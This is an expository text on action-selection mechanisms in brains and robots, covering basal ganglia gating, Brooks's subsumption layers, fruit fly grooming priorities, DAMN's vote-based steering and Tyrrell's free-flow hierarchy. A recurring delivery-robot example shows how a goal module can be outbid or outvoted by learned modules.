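Brain systems that can start an action, such as turning towards food or running from a threat, connect directly to the motor areas. The basal ganglia's output nuclei fire constantly and inhibit those areas, so by default they block every action. To select an action, the basal ganglia stop inhibiting it and keep inhibiting the rest.

Prescott, Montes González and colleagues (2006), in *A robot model of the basal ganglia*, describe the circuit in equations and use it to control a robot. Each possible action has its own channel, and its salience enters through two input regions:

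1. In the striatum, a threshold filters out weak requests. A request that passes the threshold inhibits the output of its own channel only.
2. The subthalamic nucleus excites the output of every channel. This strengthens the block on the losers, while the striatum's inhibition outweighs the excitation in the winning channel.
3. Another nucleus, the globus pallidus, keeps the excitation in check when many channels are active.
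4. The released action strengthens its own salience through a loop that runs through the thalamus and cortex. This feedback provides persistence.

The model converts the output of each channel, *y*, into a gating signal:

*e* = L(1 − *y*/*c*)

Here *c* is the output when no action has any salience, and L limits values to between 0 and 1. The robot multiplies each action's motor commands by its *e* and adds the results, so an action with *e* = 1 controls the wheels at full strength and one with *e* = 0 has no influence.

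For five channels with no salience, the equations give *c* = 0.169. Suppose one channel receives a salience of 0.5 and the others stay at zero, with simulated dopamine at its usual level of 0.2. Once the circuit settles, the active channel's output has dropped to 0, so its *e* is 1. The outputs of the other four have risen to about 0.54, so those channels are under much stronger inhibition than when the robot was at rest. For them, 1 − *y*/*c* is about −2.2, so L sets their *e* to 0. If the winner's output had fallen only to 0.042, its *e* would be 0.75 and the robot would carry out the action at roughly three-quarters strength.

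In recordings from an output nucleus in rats, 79 per cent of the cells whose firing changed with movement fired more and 21 per cent fired less. Prescott and colleagues point out that this would be expected if each movement has one winner and many losers, although the recordings don't identify which cells belong to which action. Drugs that silence the output nucleus provide more direct evidence. Rats given these drugs turn towards anything that touches their whiskers and try to bite it, and they don't get used to repeated touches. Without the constant inhibition, they apparently cannot hold back a triggered response.

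### What the selector doesn't know

The circuit compares only saliences, so it treats two equally salient actions alike even if one serves the agent's objective and the other defeats it. A goal module competing in such a circuit gets no priority for representing the objective correctly.

Suppose the office delivery robot used a selector of this kind. The lift doors open at the second floor, and the learned policy bids 0.6 for rolling out. If the parcel is for the second floor, the goal module also bids 0.5 for rolling out. If the dispatcher changes the address to the third floor, the goal module bids 0.5 for staying in the lift instead. The robot still rolls out because 0.6 is higher than 0.5, even though the goal module has the correct address. To keep the robot in the lift, the dispatcher would need a way to raise the goal module's bid or lower the policy's.

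Persistence can keep a policy in control even when the goal module has higher salience. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation* simulated the basal ganglia without a robot and found settings at which a competing action needed 176 per cent of the current action's salience to replace it. At that ratio, a policy in control with a salience of 0.4 would stay in control until the goal module's salience reached about 0.70.

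The objective could instead influence the salience of every action without competing as a channel itself. Redgrave and colleagues suggest that, in the striatum, information about context may raise or lower the salience of commands from elsewhere. A goal module that worked this way could make rolling out less attractive on the wrong floor. Its weight would still limit its influence, and the selector could not detect whether that weight was too small.

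### Five behaviours in a small arena

Prescott and colleagues tested the circuit on the foraging robot described earlier, a Khepera six centimetres across with two wheels and a gripper. Its task imitated the behaviour of a hungry rat, which keeps to the walls of an unfamiliar box at first and later carries food from the middle to a corner. The robot could look for a wall, follow it, look for a cylinder, pick it up or put it down in a lit corner. Its simulated hunger dropped to zero whenever it delivered a cylinder.

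The first important choice was when to stop following the wall and look for food. The saliences of the two behaviours were

seek = 0.45 × hunger − 0.06 × fear − 0.12 × cylinder − 0.12 × gripper

follow = 0.25 + 0.21 × fear + 0.12 × wall + 0.14 × gripper + 0.25 × busy

The signals for cylinder, gripper and wall are +1 if the robot detects the thing in question and −1 if it doesn't. The busy signal helps the robot to keep following when its view of the wall is briefly unclear, and is otherwise 0. For a robot next to a wall with an empty gripper and no cylinder nearby, the formulas give these values:

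| Time | Fear | Hunger | Seek | Follow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.27 | 0.44 |
| 30 s | 0.86 | 0.50 | 0.41 | 0.41 |
| 52 s | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.52 | 0.39 |

In a typical trial, the robot switched from following to seeking at 52 seconds, when seeking was a third more salient. An arbiter that always picked the more salient behaviour would have switched at about 30 seconds. Over five five-minute trials, the selected behaviour was less salient than its closest rival on 10.1 per cent of time-steps.

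To pick up a cylinder, the robot has to back away to make room for its arm, and at that distance it can no longer detect the cylinder. If the robot's hunger is 0.8 and its fear is 0.7, picking up has a salience of 0.63 and seeking 0.32 while the cylinder is in view. When the robot backs away, picking up drops to 0.21 and seeking rises to 0.56, so simple winner-take-all would switch it back to seeking before it had picked the cylinder up. The robot avoids this because picking up has its own busy signal, which adds 0.78 to its salience until the arm is back up. The extra salience has to come from the behaviour itself because nothing else in the robot keeps track of the unfinished task.

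With these additions, the robot selected one action fully and suppressed the rest on 84 per cent of time-steps. On the others, it made only a partial selection or selected nothing.

### How selection breaks down

In another experiment, Prescott and colleagues added 0.4 to the salience of every behaviour at every step. The order of the saliences stayed the same, so a pure winner-take-all rule would have made the same choices. But the robot completed no foraging sequences in five two-minute trials. It kept approaching a cylinder, backing away and starting again. Each trial contained about 14 bouts of seeking and 14 of picking up, compared with fewer than four of each in the normal five-minute trials.

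When the robot lost sight of the cylinder, the circuit briefly released seeking and picking up together because all saliences were so high. This weakened the feedback from the thalamus, which also ran the timer for picking up. The timer stopped, the busy signal disappeared, and the circuit selected seeking. Then the robot found the cylinder again and the cycle repeated. Prescott and colleagues call such a loop a behavioural trap.

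Dopamine affects how easily the basal ganglia release actions. In the model, it strengthens the striatal pathway that releases an action and weakens another that holds actions back. *Simulated Dopamine Modulation* varied the level from 0 to 0.5 in a simulation without a body and from 0.03 to 0.46 on the robot. In all 30 trials at levels between 0.20 and 0.28, the robot first kept to the walls and later delivered a cylinder. It failed in every trial at 0.12 or below and at 0.46. Most other levels gave mixed results.

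When dopamine was low, the gate opened only partly and the robot moved slowly. At a dopamine level of 0.03, it stood still for an average of 38 seconds in a two-minute trial, although its drives were strong enough to make it move. At 0.12, when it tried to pick up a cylinder, it usually abandoned the attempt before raising its arm. Its sensors then registered the lowered arm as an obstacle, and it circled slowly until the trial ended.

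When dopamine was high, the motor commands of losing behaviours leaked into the winner's movements. A robot following a wall would also turn slightly towards open space, as cylinder-seeking required. It could then lose contact with the wall, which made wall-following less salient. The researchers also ran the robot with the losers' motor commands set to zero. At high dopamine levels, it left the wall after 32 seconds on average with the leak and 45 without it. A losing behaviour can therefore take control earlier than its salience alone would allow, because it disrupts the winner. At the two dopamine levels just below the highest, the leak also raised the number of separate bouts of behaviour the robot needed to deliver its first cylinder from about 9 to 21.

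Hunger helped the robot at low dopamine levels and hindered it at high ones. Hunger kept rising during the search, so a robot that found a cylinder late was hungrier when it tried to pick it up. At a dopamine level of 0.15, the successful robots had found their cylinder after 67 seconds, compared with 52 for the unsuccessful ones. At 0.40 and 0.43, the successful robots had found it after 37 seconds, compared with 63. Strong motivation makes up for a gate that barely opens, but it makes leakage worse when the gate opens too easily. The low-dopamine result fits what happens in people with Parkinson's disease, who lack dopamine and have trouble starting to move, but sometimes move almost normally in an emergency such as a fire.

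No dopamine level let the circuit choose cleanly between two strong, equally salient actions. At low levels it released neither action, or released one or both only partly, and at high levels it released both, at least partly. At medium levels, the robot selected a single action cleanly 89 to 95 per cent of the time, compared with 73 to 81 per cent in the simulation. The robot did better because it seldom faced such conflicts, whereas the simulation covered every combination of two saliences. A designer who tests an agent only in ordinary situations could therefore miss this fault.

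Like animals in strong conflicts, the overloaded robot started actions without finishing them, alternated between two behaviours and mixed its movements. It showed nothing like displacement preening, because all five of its behaviours were part of the task. The resemblance gives the model some support, but other arbiters could break down in similar ways. Tyrrell objects to winner-take-all selection because, even when it works perfectly, it ignores which actions would have served the losing behaviours.

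### A learned network among the competitors

In the Khepera experiments, people had designed all the competing behaviours. In *The value of information and the emergence of communication*, Montes-Gonzalez (2026) used the basal ganglia model to let an evolved neural network compete with built-in reflexes for exploring and avoiding obstacles. Two simulated robots had to find a patch of food that they could detect only by driving over it, and they could send each other a simple signal. The network set the wheel speeds, controlled when to signal and produced a bid for control. Evolution favoured networks whose robots spent more time on the food.

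The reflexes made the robots worse at the task. The robots spent 58.7 per cent of their time on the food when the network alone was in control, but 25.7 per cent when the reflexes competed at priorities that Montes-Gonzalez had set by hand. This rose to 36.2 per cent when the priorities evolved together with the network.

The robots did best when both were on the food, but the avoidance reflex treated the partner as an obstacle. This was a fairly small problem, because under the hand-set priorities avoidance came just before only 5 of the 46 times a robot left the food. The larger problem was apparently that the reflexes interrupted the network's search by taking control about a third of the time, nearly always when the robot was away from the food.

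In all three runs with evolved priorities, evolution weakened the reflexes, so obstacles triggered avoidance less strongly and suppressed the network less. These were only three runs on one simulated task, but their scores were similar, ranging from 35.6 to 36.9 per cent.

The selector was as persistent as intended. In a separate test with two evenly matched channels and noisy input, it switched only twice in 1,000 steps, while a rule that always picked the larger number switched 500 times. But persistence cannot correct a bid that is too high for the task, and the reflexes' bids came from priorities designed for a robot on its own.

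These robots had no goal module, and time spent on food was the experimenter's standard for judging them. The reflexes therefore did not override a goal when they won, but a learned policy in a hybrid agent could bid too high in the same way.

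## Subsumption: fixed priority between layers

In winner-take-all selection, a component that bids too high can take control at the wrong moment. *A Robust Layered Control System For A Mobile Robot* (Brooks, 1986) describes a robot controlled in layers. Brooks decided in advance where each layer could replace or block the signals of the layers below, so the components do not bid. He called the design a subsumption architecture because a higher layer can subsume, or take over, the role of a lower one.

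Most mobile robots of the time built a model of the world from their sensor readings, worked out a plan and then carried it out. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes two problems with this approach. The world could change while the robot was still planning, and if one step turned out differently than expected, the robot carried on with later steps that no longer made sense. Researchers sometimes had to run after a robot to press its emergency stop button.

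Brooks divided the controller by task instead. Layer 0 keeps the robot from touching things, layer 1 makes it wander, and layer 2 picks a distant place and heads for it. Layer 0 connects the sonar sensors to the wheels and works on its own. Brooks tested it thoroughly and then left it unchanged while he added the others. Each new layer reads data from the layers below and sends messages into them, so layer 2 controls the wheels through layers 1 and 0.

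### Suppression and inhibition

Each layer consists of modules, small programs that send each other messages along fixed connections called wires. A wire can interfere with a module in two ways. Suppression replaces a module's usual input with a new message and blocks the usual input for a set time. Inhibition blocks a module's output for a set time without replacing it. In both cases, the blocked messages are permanently lost.

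The set time matters when the higher layer is slow. Suppose it sends a message every *P* seconds, and each message suppresses the lower layer for *T* seconds. If *T* is shorter than *P*, the lower layer can get through for this fraction of the time:

1 − *T*/*P*

If the higher layer sends a message every 2 seconds and each message suppresses the lower layer for 1.5 seconds, the lower layer can control the wheels a quarter of the time, even though the higher layer has priority. Increasing the suppression time *T* to at least 2 seconds keeps the lower layer suppressed between messages. But if the higher layer then fails just after sending a message, the lower layer has to wait longer before it can act.

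### One trip across a room

In layer 2, a module called Pathplan holds the goal, which consists of an angle to turn and a distance to travel. A trip might go as follows:

1. The robot has been idle for a few seconds. Layer 2 inhibits wandering so that the robot can look for a clear path. No layer is moving the wheels, but layer 0 would do so if someone came too close.
2. Pathplan receives a goal straight ahead and sends a heading to Avoid, a module in layer 1. This suppresses the random headings from another layer 1 module, Wander. Avoid sends a command to Turn, the layer 0 module that rotates the robot. Layer 2 controls the wheels, by way of layers 1 and 0.
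3. The sonar detects a box ahead and to the left. Layer 0 works out how strongly the box should repel the robot, and Avoid combines this with Pathplan's heading. The robot turns a little to the right of its goal, so layer 1 now controls the exact direction. Avoid's command also suppresses Runaway, a layer 0 module that would simply have moved the robot away from the box.
4. The robot drives forward. Turn ignores all messages until the movement is over, so for the moment no layer can change the direction.
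5. Someone steps in front of the robot. Collide, a module in layer 0, sends a halt signal, and the robot stops. Layer 0 controls the wheels, against the last command from above.
6. Turn accepts messages again. Pathplan uses readings from the wheels to work out how far the robot has come, and sends a new heading. Layer 2 is back in control, and layer 1 adjusts the direction.
7. Close to the goal, Pathplan stops sending headings. Those from Wander get through again, and layer 1 controls the wheels.

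In step 3, Avoid treats the heading as a force that pulls the robot and each obstacle as a force that pushes it away. The push falls with the square of the distance. As an invented example, suppose the pull is 1 and the push from an obstacle *r* metres away is 0.5/*r*². A box one metre away, at 45 degrees to the left, pushes the robot back by 0.35 and to the right by 0.35. The net force is 0.65 forwards and 0.35 to the right, so the robot heads about 29 degrees to the right of its goal.

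A wall straight ahead only pushes the robot backwards. With the same numbers, this push cancels the pull towards the goal when the robot is 0.71 metres from the wall. Brooks saw this happen with the real robot. If a sonar error led it to choose a goal behind a wall, it usually stopped in front of the wall, because Avoid sends no command when the resulting movement would be trivial. After a few seconds, layer 2 detected that the robot was idle and looked for a new path, although no module had detected that the goal was unreachable.

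Otherwise the robot did well. It drove around a laboratory and a machine room for several hours without hitting anything, although Brooks admits that the moving obstacles were deliberately slow. When people walked in front of it, it went around them and still reached its goal. With only layer 0 running, it had no destination, and two people could herd it through doors.

### Who can override whom

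A higher layer can override a lower one wherever the designer has given it a suppressing or inhibiting wire. The lower layer acts by default when no message from above is overriding it. It can also stop a movement that a higher layer has commanded, if it has a wire for that, as Collide does. Priority therefore belongs to particular connections, so a layer can have it at one point in the circuit and lack it at another.

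Pathplan is a simple goal module that influences the robot only through its wire to Avoid. If someone cut that wire, Pathplan would keep computing correct headings while the robot wandered. Making the goal more important would not help, because the messages carry no measure of importance.

If the designer of the office delivery robot puts the learned policy above the goal module, the robot leaves the lift at the second floor whenever the policy sends that command, whatever the delivery address is. If the goal module is above the policy, it can keep the robot in the lift, but only if its message arrives in time. If the goal module needs three seconds to check the address and the policy sends its command after one, the robot will be in the corridor before the goal module has sent anything.

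### Fixed order and urgent needs

Brooks knew that the importance of a goal can change. His example is a robot that inspects railway tracks. When it hears a train, getting off the tracks matters much more than inspecting the last ten ties. A subsumption robot can manage this with a higher layer that sends no messages until it detects a train. The order of the layers is fixed, but the situation determines when each sends messages.

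Fixed priority works less well for needs that come in degrees. Suppose a charging layer sits above the inspection layer and becomes active when the battery falls below 20 per cent. It will interrupt the inspection at 19 per cent with one tie left, just as it would at 2 per cent with a hundred left. The designer can add a condition for the last tie, but must anticipate every such case. An arbiter that compared the urgency of the two needs could let the robot finish the last tie at 19 per cent and send it to charge immediately at 2 per cent.

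Simon (1967), in *Motivational and Emotional Controls of Cognition*, had already proposed a way to handle urgency. He started from an organism that has many needs but can process only one thing at a time. Such an organism needs a mechanism that ends the pursuit of each goal, so that no goal takes up all its time. It also needs an interrupt, which lets an urgent need break into whatever the organism is doing. Simon thought interrupts have the properties people usually attribute to emotion.

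Brooks's robot has a version of both. Pathplan stops when the robot is near its destination, and Collide can interrupt a movement. But Collide responds only to an object straight ahead. If there were one while the robot was on the railway tracks, Collide would stop the robot there even with a train coming from behind.

Engineers can add an interrupt to almost any arbiter. Scheutz and Andronache, in *Architectural Mechanisms for Dynamic Changes of Behavior Selection Strategies in Behavior-Based Systems*, describe alarm systems that can take control of a robot's wheels from any behaviour in an emergency, or change the selection rule until the emergency is over. According to *Cross paradigm analysis of autonomous agent architecture*, priorities are hard to specify in robots without central control, while a central controller that focuses on one task may miss a danger. An alarm system can catch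 the danger, but someone still has to decide what should trigger it.

### The cleaning order of fruit flies

Fruit flies appear to have a fixed order of priority for cleaning themselves. In *A suppression hierarchy among competing motor programs drives sequential grooming in Drosophila* (2014), Seeds, Ravbar and colleagues coated flies in yellow dust. The flies cleaned their eyes first, then their antennae, abdomen, wings and thorax, though they sometimes went back to earlier parts.

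The researchers then made these movements compete. They used flies in which warming to 30 °C activated the neurons for one cleaning movement, covered them in dust, and measured how much dust was left after 25 minutes. When warming activated head cleaning, the rear of the body stayed dirty. When it activated abdomen cleaning, the flies still cleaned their heads first, then kept cleaning the abdomen, so the wings and thorax stayed dirty. Head cleaning could suppress abdomen cleaning even when warming strongly activated the abdomen-cleaning neurons, but abdomen cleaning did not suppress head cleaning.

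The sequence seems to depend on the dust rather than on each movement triggering the next. Seeds and colleagues tested this by cooling the flies to switch the driven movement off. Dusty flies then went on to the next dirty part, but flies without dust did not start the next movement in the order. Cleaning a part removes the dust that drives the movement, which releases the next movement, much as Wander takes over when Pathplan stops sending headings.

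In *Simultaneous activation of parallel sensory pathways promotes a grooming sequence in Drosophila*, Hampel, McKellar and colleagues (2017) replaced the dust with light that activated touch-sensitive neurons all over the body for five seconds. Intact flies groomed their heads while the light was on and their rear after it went off. If the light came on again, they went back to grooming their heads. Flies without heads groomed their rear while the light was still on. The circuits for rear grooming can evidently respond at once, but head grooming holds them back in intact flies. Unlike a subsumption robot, which loses the blocked messages, the flies kept some trace of the earlier stimulation and acted on it later.

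Defence in vertebrates has a similar structure. A frog without a brain still wipes acid off its skin, because the spinal cord can produce the movement alone. A person's hand also pulls back from a hot dish by reflex, but if the person expects the heat, the brain can often suppress the reflex until there is somewhere to put the dish down.

The flies' cleaning order was less fixed than it looked. Zhang, Guo and Simpson (2020), in *Spatial Comparisons of Mechanosensory Information Govern the Grooming Sequence in Drosophila*, aimed separate beams of light at the front and rear of tethered flies. A bright enough beam on the rear shifted the flies towards cleaning the rear, even when the front beam was strong enough to trigger head cleaning, so head cleaning did not have absolute priority. In one test, head and rear cleaning were evenly matched at 30 microwatts on the front and 52 on the rear.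 This balance was much the same whether the front beam was getting brighter or dimmer when it reached that point.

Zhang and colleagues explain the usual cleaning order by the number of bristles that detect dust. The head has about 1,200, the abdomen 600 and the wings 400. If every bristle is equally dusty, the head starts with twice the abdomen's input. In their model the fly cleans the part with the strongest input, so it removes roughly half the dust from its head before the abdomen's input matches the head's. This winner-take-all selection looks like a fixed order because the head normally starts with the strongest input.

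Bristle numbers are unlikely to be the whole explanation. Calle-Schuler, Santana-Cruz and colleagues (2026) mapped the connections of the bristle neurons on the fly's head in *A comprehensive mechanosensory connectome reveals a somatotopically organized neural circuit architecture*. Flies clean their eyes first, but the 405 neurons they mapped for the eyes have only 9 per cent of the connections, while the 35 neurons of the taste bristles on the proboscis, the fly's mouthpart, have 45 per cent. The bristle neurons also receive a lot of inhibition, which could reduce the input from lower-priority parts. Flies may well combine a built-in bias with a comparison of inputs, and someone who had watched only evenly dusted flies could easily have missed the comparison.

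### Why adding layers became difficult

Brooks (1985) expected layers to make robots more robust. In *A Mobile Robot Project*, he compared ordinary robot controllers to diamonds, which a single flaw can ruin, and animal brains to balls of mud. In his account, evolution adds new lumps over old ones, some of which remain as a backup. He admitted that his knowledge of evolution came from magazines and popular books.

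Hartley and Pipitone tried the architecture and reported in 1991 that its layers were not independent enough (quoted in Gat). Because upper layers interfere with the inner workings of lower ones, even a small change to a low layer or to the vehicle could mean redesigning the whole controller. In Brooks's robot, for example, an engineer who replaced Turn with a different steering module would also have to rebuild the wire from Avoid.

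Brooks let modules communicate through the world, with one module reacting to what another had done. Hartley and Pipitone seldom found this useful, because the same situation can call for different actions. For example, a robot next to a table with a can on it may have come to collect the can, or may have just put it down. They also found that the ranking of two behaviours was sometimes arbitrary, and that the lower-ranked one sometimes ought to win.

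The most ambitious subsumption robot was Herbert, which collected soda cans in an office. Gat, who had designed a rival architecture, found no record that Herbert had ever completed the whole task without a mistake. But he also points out that the task was unusually hard.

Some engineers kept subsumption but tried to fix its weaknesses. In *Planning in Subsumption Architectures*, Chalfant (1994) proposed giving each behaviour module a way to predict the effects of its actions. The robot could then test different plans on simulated sensor readings before it moved.

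### Plans as advice

Other engineers changed what the higher layers send down. In the robots Tooth and Rocky III, higher layers gave lower ones input or advice instead of overriding their results. Gat compares this with work from 1990 by Payton and by Agre and Chapman. A route sent as a command replaces whatever the lower layer would have done. The lower layer can weigh advice against what the sensors detect, so the planner doesn't need to account for every chair in the corridor.

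Brooks's robot already used both commands and advice. Pathplan's heading acts as a command when it completely replaces Wander's headings, and as advice when Avoid adds it to the push from obstacles. Adding the two lets the robot drive around a box on its way to the goal, but it also means a wall could bring the robot to a standstill. Advice therefore makes a goal easier to carry out in a cluttered room, but also lets lower layers block it.

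Tooth was 30 centimetres long and had two small processors with about 2,000 bytes of memory each. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and carried them to a light bulb. Tooth and Rocky III completed many dozens of trials without failing. Their weakness was that giving them a different task meant rewriting the control program, so they had no goal module in the sense used here.

At least three groups solved this problem at about the same time with very similar designs. A controller runs simple behaviours such as following a wall, and a slow planner makes longer-term plans. A sequencer between them chooses which behaviour the controller runs and with what settings. In Gat's version, the sequencer also controls the planner, so a plan affects the robot's wheels only if the sequencer uses it. Like these robots, some AI agents divide the work between a planner and an executor.

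Gat also requires the simple behaviours to detect when they have failed. Brooks's robot gave up on a goal behind a wall only because it had stood still for a few seconds. A behaviour that met Gat's requirement would report that it could not get through, and the sequencer or planner could then look for another route to the same goal.

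## Voting between modules, and how a goal module is outvoted

In *On Aggression*, the ethologist Konrad Lorenz wrote of a "parliament of instincts", in which several drives shape an animal's behaviour together. He later argued, in a remark Tyrrell quotes, that a higher animal's behaviour is "almost always a compromise made among several necessities". For example, a dog's face can show fear and aggression at once, each at any strength from slight to extreme. If the stronger drive completely suppressed the other, the face would presumably show only the stronger.

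The roboticists Julio Rosenblatt and David Payton objected in 1989 that suppression in a subsumption robot discards the lower layer's preferences along with its command. Suppose a layer that avoids obstacles sends the command to turn left, and a higher layer overrides it. The robot then loses the information that going straight ahead would have been almost as safe and that turning right would have caused a crash. Rosenblatt and Payton proposed that each module should score many actions instead of sending one command, so that a module whose first choice loses can still affect which of the other actions wins.

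### One choice, at the level of actions

Tyrrell calls this design a free-flow hierarchy. Hunger adds to the score for finding food, which adds to the scores of particular actions such as eating or moving west. Other systems add to the scores of actions at the same time, and can also subtract from them. The agent chooses only once, at the end, between actions. In a rigid hierarchy, the agent first picks a system, such as feeding, and then picks an action using only that system's preferences.

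Tyrrell compares the two designs to two ways of running a cabinet. In the rigid version, the prime minister decides which department has the most at stake and adopts the policy that suits it best. In the free-flow version, the prime minister asks every minister about every policy before choosing one. The minister for unemployment may strongly oppose one policy and have no view on the rest, while the foreign minister mildly prefers another.

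Suppose an animal has a cliff to the north and food to the west, and avoiding the cliff is the more urgent need. A rigid hierarchy moves the animal south, directly away from the cliff. A free-flow hierarchy moves it west, because the avoidance system opposes only movement north. A compromise action, in the strict sense, is no system's first choice but is best when all preferences are combined. Moving west doesn't qualify because it is the feeding system's first choice, but moving south-west could qualify if there were food to the west and water to the south.

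A rigid hierarchy also needs a lot of information at the top. Choosing well between feeding and drinking requires information about whether water is within reach, although this matters for only a few actions. Tyrrell calls this a sensory bottleneck. In a free-flow hierarchy, the sight of water can directly raise the score for drinking.

### Steering a vehicle by votes

Rosenblatt (1997), in *DAMN*, describes a robot controller that works by voting. The name stands for Distributed Architecture for Mobile Navigation, and the controller steered Carnegie Mellon University's Navlab vehicles along roads and across open country. Separate modules follow the road, avoid obstacles, keep the vehicle from tipping over and head for a goal. Each module *i* gives every possible turn *a* a vote *v* between −1 and +1. The arbiter multiplies the votes by the module's weight *w* and adds them up:

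*V*(*a*) = Σ *wᵢ vᵢ*(*a*)

The vehicle makes the turn with the highest total vote. This is safer than averaging the modules' commands. If one module steers left around a tree and another steers right, the average is to drive into the tree. With voting, the obstacle module can vote against going straight ahead. The chosen turn can also be closer to one module's preference than to the other's. In one example, the first module's votes peaked at a curvature of 0.040, a fairly gentle turn, and the second module's at 0, which is straight ahead. The arbiter chose 0.033, while a plain average would have been 0.020.

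One of the voters was a learned policy, ALVINN, a neural network trained to match camera images with steering commands. It voted for the turns that would keep the vehicle on the road. The goal-seeking module held a list of points, supplied by a person or a planner, and voted most strongly for the turn towards the next point. With both modules running, the vehicle was an early hybrid agent, and its goal module could be outvoted. Suppose ALVINN has a weight of 0.6 and gives a left turn +1 and a right turn 0, while the goal module has a weight of 0.4 and gives left 0 and right +1. Left scores 0.6 and right scores 0.4, so the vehicle turns left even though its list of points is correct. DAMN also allowed for a mode manager that could change the weights during a mission.

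Timing matters less than in a subsumption robot, because the arbiter uses the latest votes from each module. A reflex might vote ten times a second and a planner once every ten seconds, but the planner keeps its influence between votes. Its votes can be out of date, though, since a vehicle travelling at five metres a second covers 50 metres before the planner votes again.

A weighted sum doesn't guarantee safety either. Suppose the obstacle module has weight *w* and the other modules' weights add up to *W*. If the obstacle module votes −1 for a blocked turn and +1 for a clear one, the blocked turn can score as much as *W* − *w* and the clear one as little as *w* − *W*. The obstacle module is certain to prevent the blocked turn only if it outweighs all the others together (*w* > *W*).

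DAMN chose the vehicle's speed by a different rule. Each speed module set a maximum speed, and the arbiter took the lowest. A single module could hold the vehicle to 10 kilometres an hour even if twenty others allowed 50. Adding copies of a module would make no difference under this rule, but it can change the outcome when the arbiter adds up votes.

### Three actions and a growing number of voters

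Suppose the office delivery robot is again at the second floor with a parcel for the third, but now has several learned modules. It can stay in the lift (A), hold the doors and call the dispatcher (B), or roll out (C). The goal module, which has the correct address, scores A, B and C at 1.0, 0.6 and 0. Each learned module scores them at 0, 0.6 and 0.7. All modules have equal weight.

An arbiter that goes by the strongest single bid picks A, because 1.0 is the highest score any module gives. If the arbiter adds the scores of the goal module and *n* learned modules, the totals are

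A = 1.0

B = 0.6(*n* + 1)

C = 0.7*n*

| Rule | A | B | C | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest single bid | 1.0 | 0.6 | 0.7 | A |
| Sum with two learned modules | 1.0 | 1.8 | 1.4 | B |
| Sum with six learned modules | 1.0 | 4.2 | 4.2 | B and C tie |
| Sum with seven learned modules | 1.0 | 4.8 | 4.9 | C |

With two learned modules, the robot calls the dispatcher. This is a compromise rather than an override, because no module ranks that action highest, and it is sensible if the modules disagree about where the parcel should go. With seven, the robot rolls out onto the wrong floor, and the learned modules have overridden the goal module. The address and each module's scores are the same in both cases, but in the second more modules share the same preference.

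More votes can be a good reason to change the decision if the modules have independent evidence. Suppose seven modules each identify the right floor 70 per cent of the time, and their mistakes are unrelated. The majority will be right about 87 per cent of the time. If all seven learned the same habit from the same deliveries, they make the same mistakes, and the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time. Duplicated modules add votes without adding evidence, but an arbiter that only adds scores gives their votes the same weight as independent ones.

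A designer could give the goal module more weight. Against seven learned modules, a weight above about 1.17 is enough to make B win again, but A wins only if the weight is above 10.5. That weight is so high because the goal module gives B a score of 0.6, only 0.4 below its score for A, while the seven learned modules together score B 4.2 higher than A.

Alternatively, the learned modules could share a single module's weight. The totals would then be 1.0, 1.2 and 0.7 regardless of the number of learned modules, and the robot would call the dispatcher. This works if someone knows which modules are copies. Dividing the weight fairly is harder when modules share only some of their training data, and the method fails if modules can set their own weights.

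### One motive counted several times

Tyrrell first tested a free-flow hierarchy on a simulated animal that had to eat, drink, avoid predators, keep clean, sleep and mate. His first version mostly added up the preferences for each action. The animal spent its whole life moving and never mated, because many systems could support moving in some direction but only a few could support eating or mating.

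Some of this support came from a single need. Suppose a hungry animal sees food to the west, remembers other food further west and has not yet explored that area. These are three reasons to go west, but they all come from hunger. If the animal eats its fill of the food it can see, the other two reasons disappear, so adding up all three exaggerates the value of going west.

Even when an action serves separate needs, its value isn't always the sum of their benefits. A mate, water and shade might all lie to the north-east of an animal. Tyrrell concludes that going that way is worth considerably less than the three benefits added together, because by the time the animal has courted the mate and drunk the water, a predator may have interrupted it or the day may have cooled.

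Tyrrell reduced the scores of actions whose benefit would come late or might not come at all, so that eating the food at hand would usually beat walking to food elsewhere. When he reduced them too much, a very hungry animal would not walk to food in plain sight, so he made the reductions milder. He also replaced simple addition with a rule somewhere between taking the largest preference and adding them all. With this rule but without the reductions, the animal still never mated.

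A simplified version of such a rule shows how it affects the delivery robot:

score = largest preference + *α* × sum of preferences

With *α* = 0.05, the goal module's first choice, A, wins against up to nine learned modules. A and C tie when there are ten, and C wins when there are more. The rule protects the goal module against duplicates, but B never wins, so the robot doesn't call the dispatcher even when that would be a reasonable compromise.

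### Tyrrell's comparison

Tyrrell compared his extended free-flow hierarchy with four other mechanisms. The simulated animal saw poorly and could lose its way, and its score was the number of times it mated before it died. He ran each mechanism about 6,600 times, divided between a standard world and three altered versions. Version 1 changed what the animal could see, version 2 made it harder to keep track of its position, and version 3 changed how its actions worked, including how often they went wrong. He spent about the same time tuning each mechanism by hand.

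| Mechanism | Standard | Version 1 | Version 2 | Version 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extended free-flow hierarchy | 8.09 | 3.61 | 8.16 | 13.38 | 8.31 |
| Drives | 6.44 | 3.29 | 6.41 | 8.78 | 6.23 |
| Rigid hierarchy | 6.69 | 3.48 | 6.48 | 7.79 | 6.11 |
| Lorenz's model | 2.39 | 1.40 | 2.48 | 4.58 | 2.71 |
| Maes's network | 0.16 | 0.22 | 0.18 | 0.43 | 0.25 |

The drives mechanism is winner-take-all, so the strongest drive alone determines what the animal does. Lorenz's model treats each drive as a tank that fills over time and empties when the animal performs the matching behaviour. Tyrrell could not find settings that kept the tank levels matched to the animal's real needs throughout its life. In a network designed by the computer scientist Pattie Maes, behaviours pass activation to one another, and a feedback loop often made the animal walk towards water when it could have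 eaten food where it stood.

The rigid hierarchy is the most useful comparison for judging the effect of voting. Tyrrell built it from the same parts as the free-flow hierarchy, but it could not combine preferences or count preferences against an action. The free-flow hierarchy scored about a third higher on average, though the test doesn't show how much each ability contributed. The rigid hierarchy also took most of its weights from the free-flow version, which may have put it at a disadvantage.

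In version 1, the three best mechanisms scored 3.61, 3.48 and 3.29. Each average has a standard error of about 0.09, so the gap between the free-flow and rigid hierarchies could easily be due to chance. Perhaps an animal that sees less has fewer opportunities to serve two needs at once. Version 3 accounts for more than half of the free-flow hierarchy's average lead over drives. Tyrrell treats small differences in score as weak evidence and puts more trust in the design faults he could trace to a cause.

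### A simpler design does as well

The scores also depend on how Tyrrell implemented each mechanism. He had to fill gaps in some of the published descriptions, and he admits that Maes's description, being precise, left him less room to interpret it favourably. He stopped adjusting her network when further repairs would have changed its basic design, but he gave Rosenblatt and Payton's design a new rule for combining preferences.

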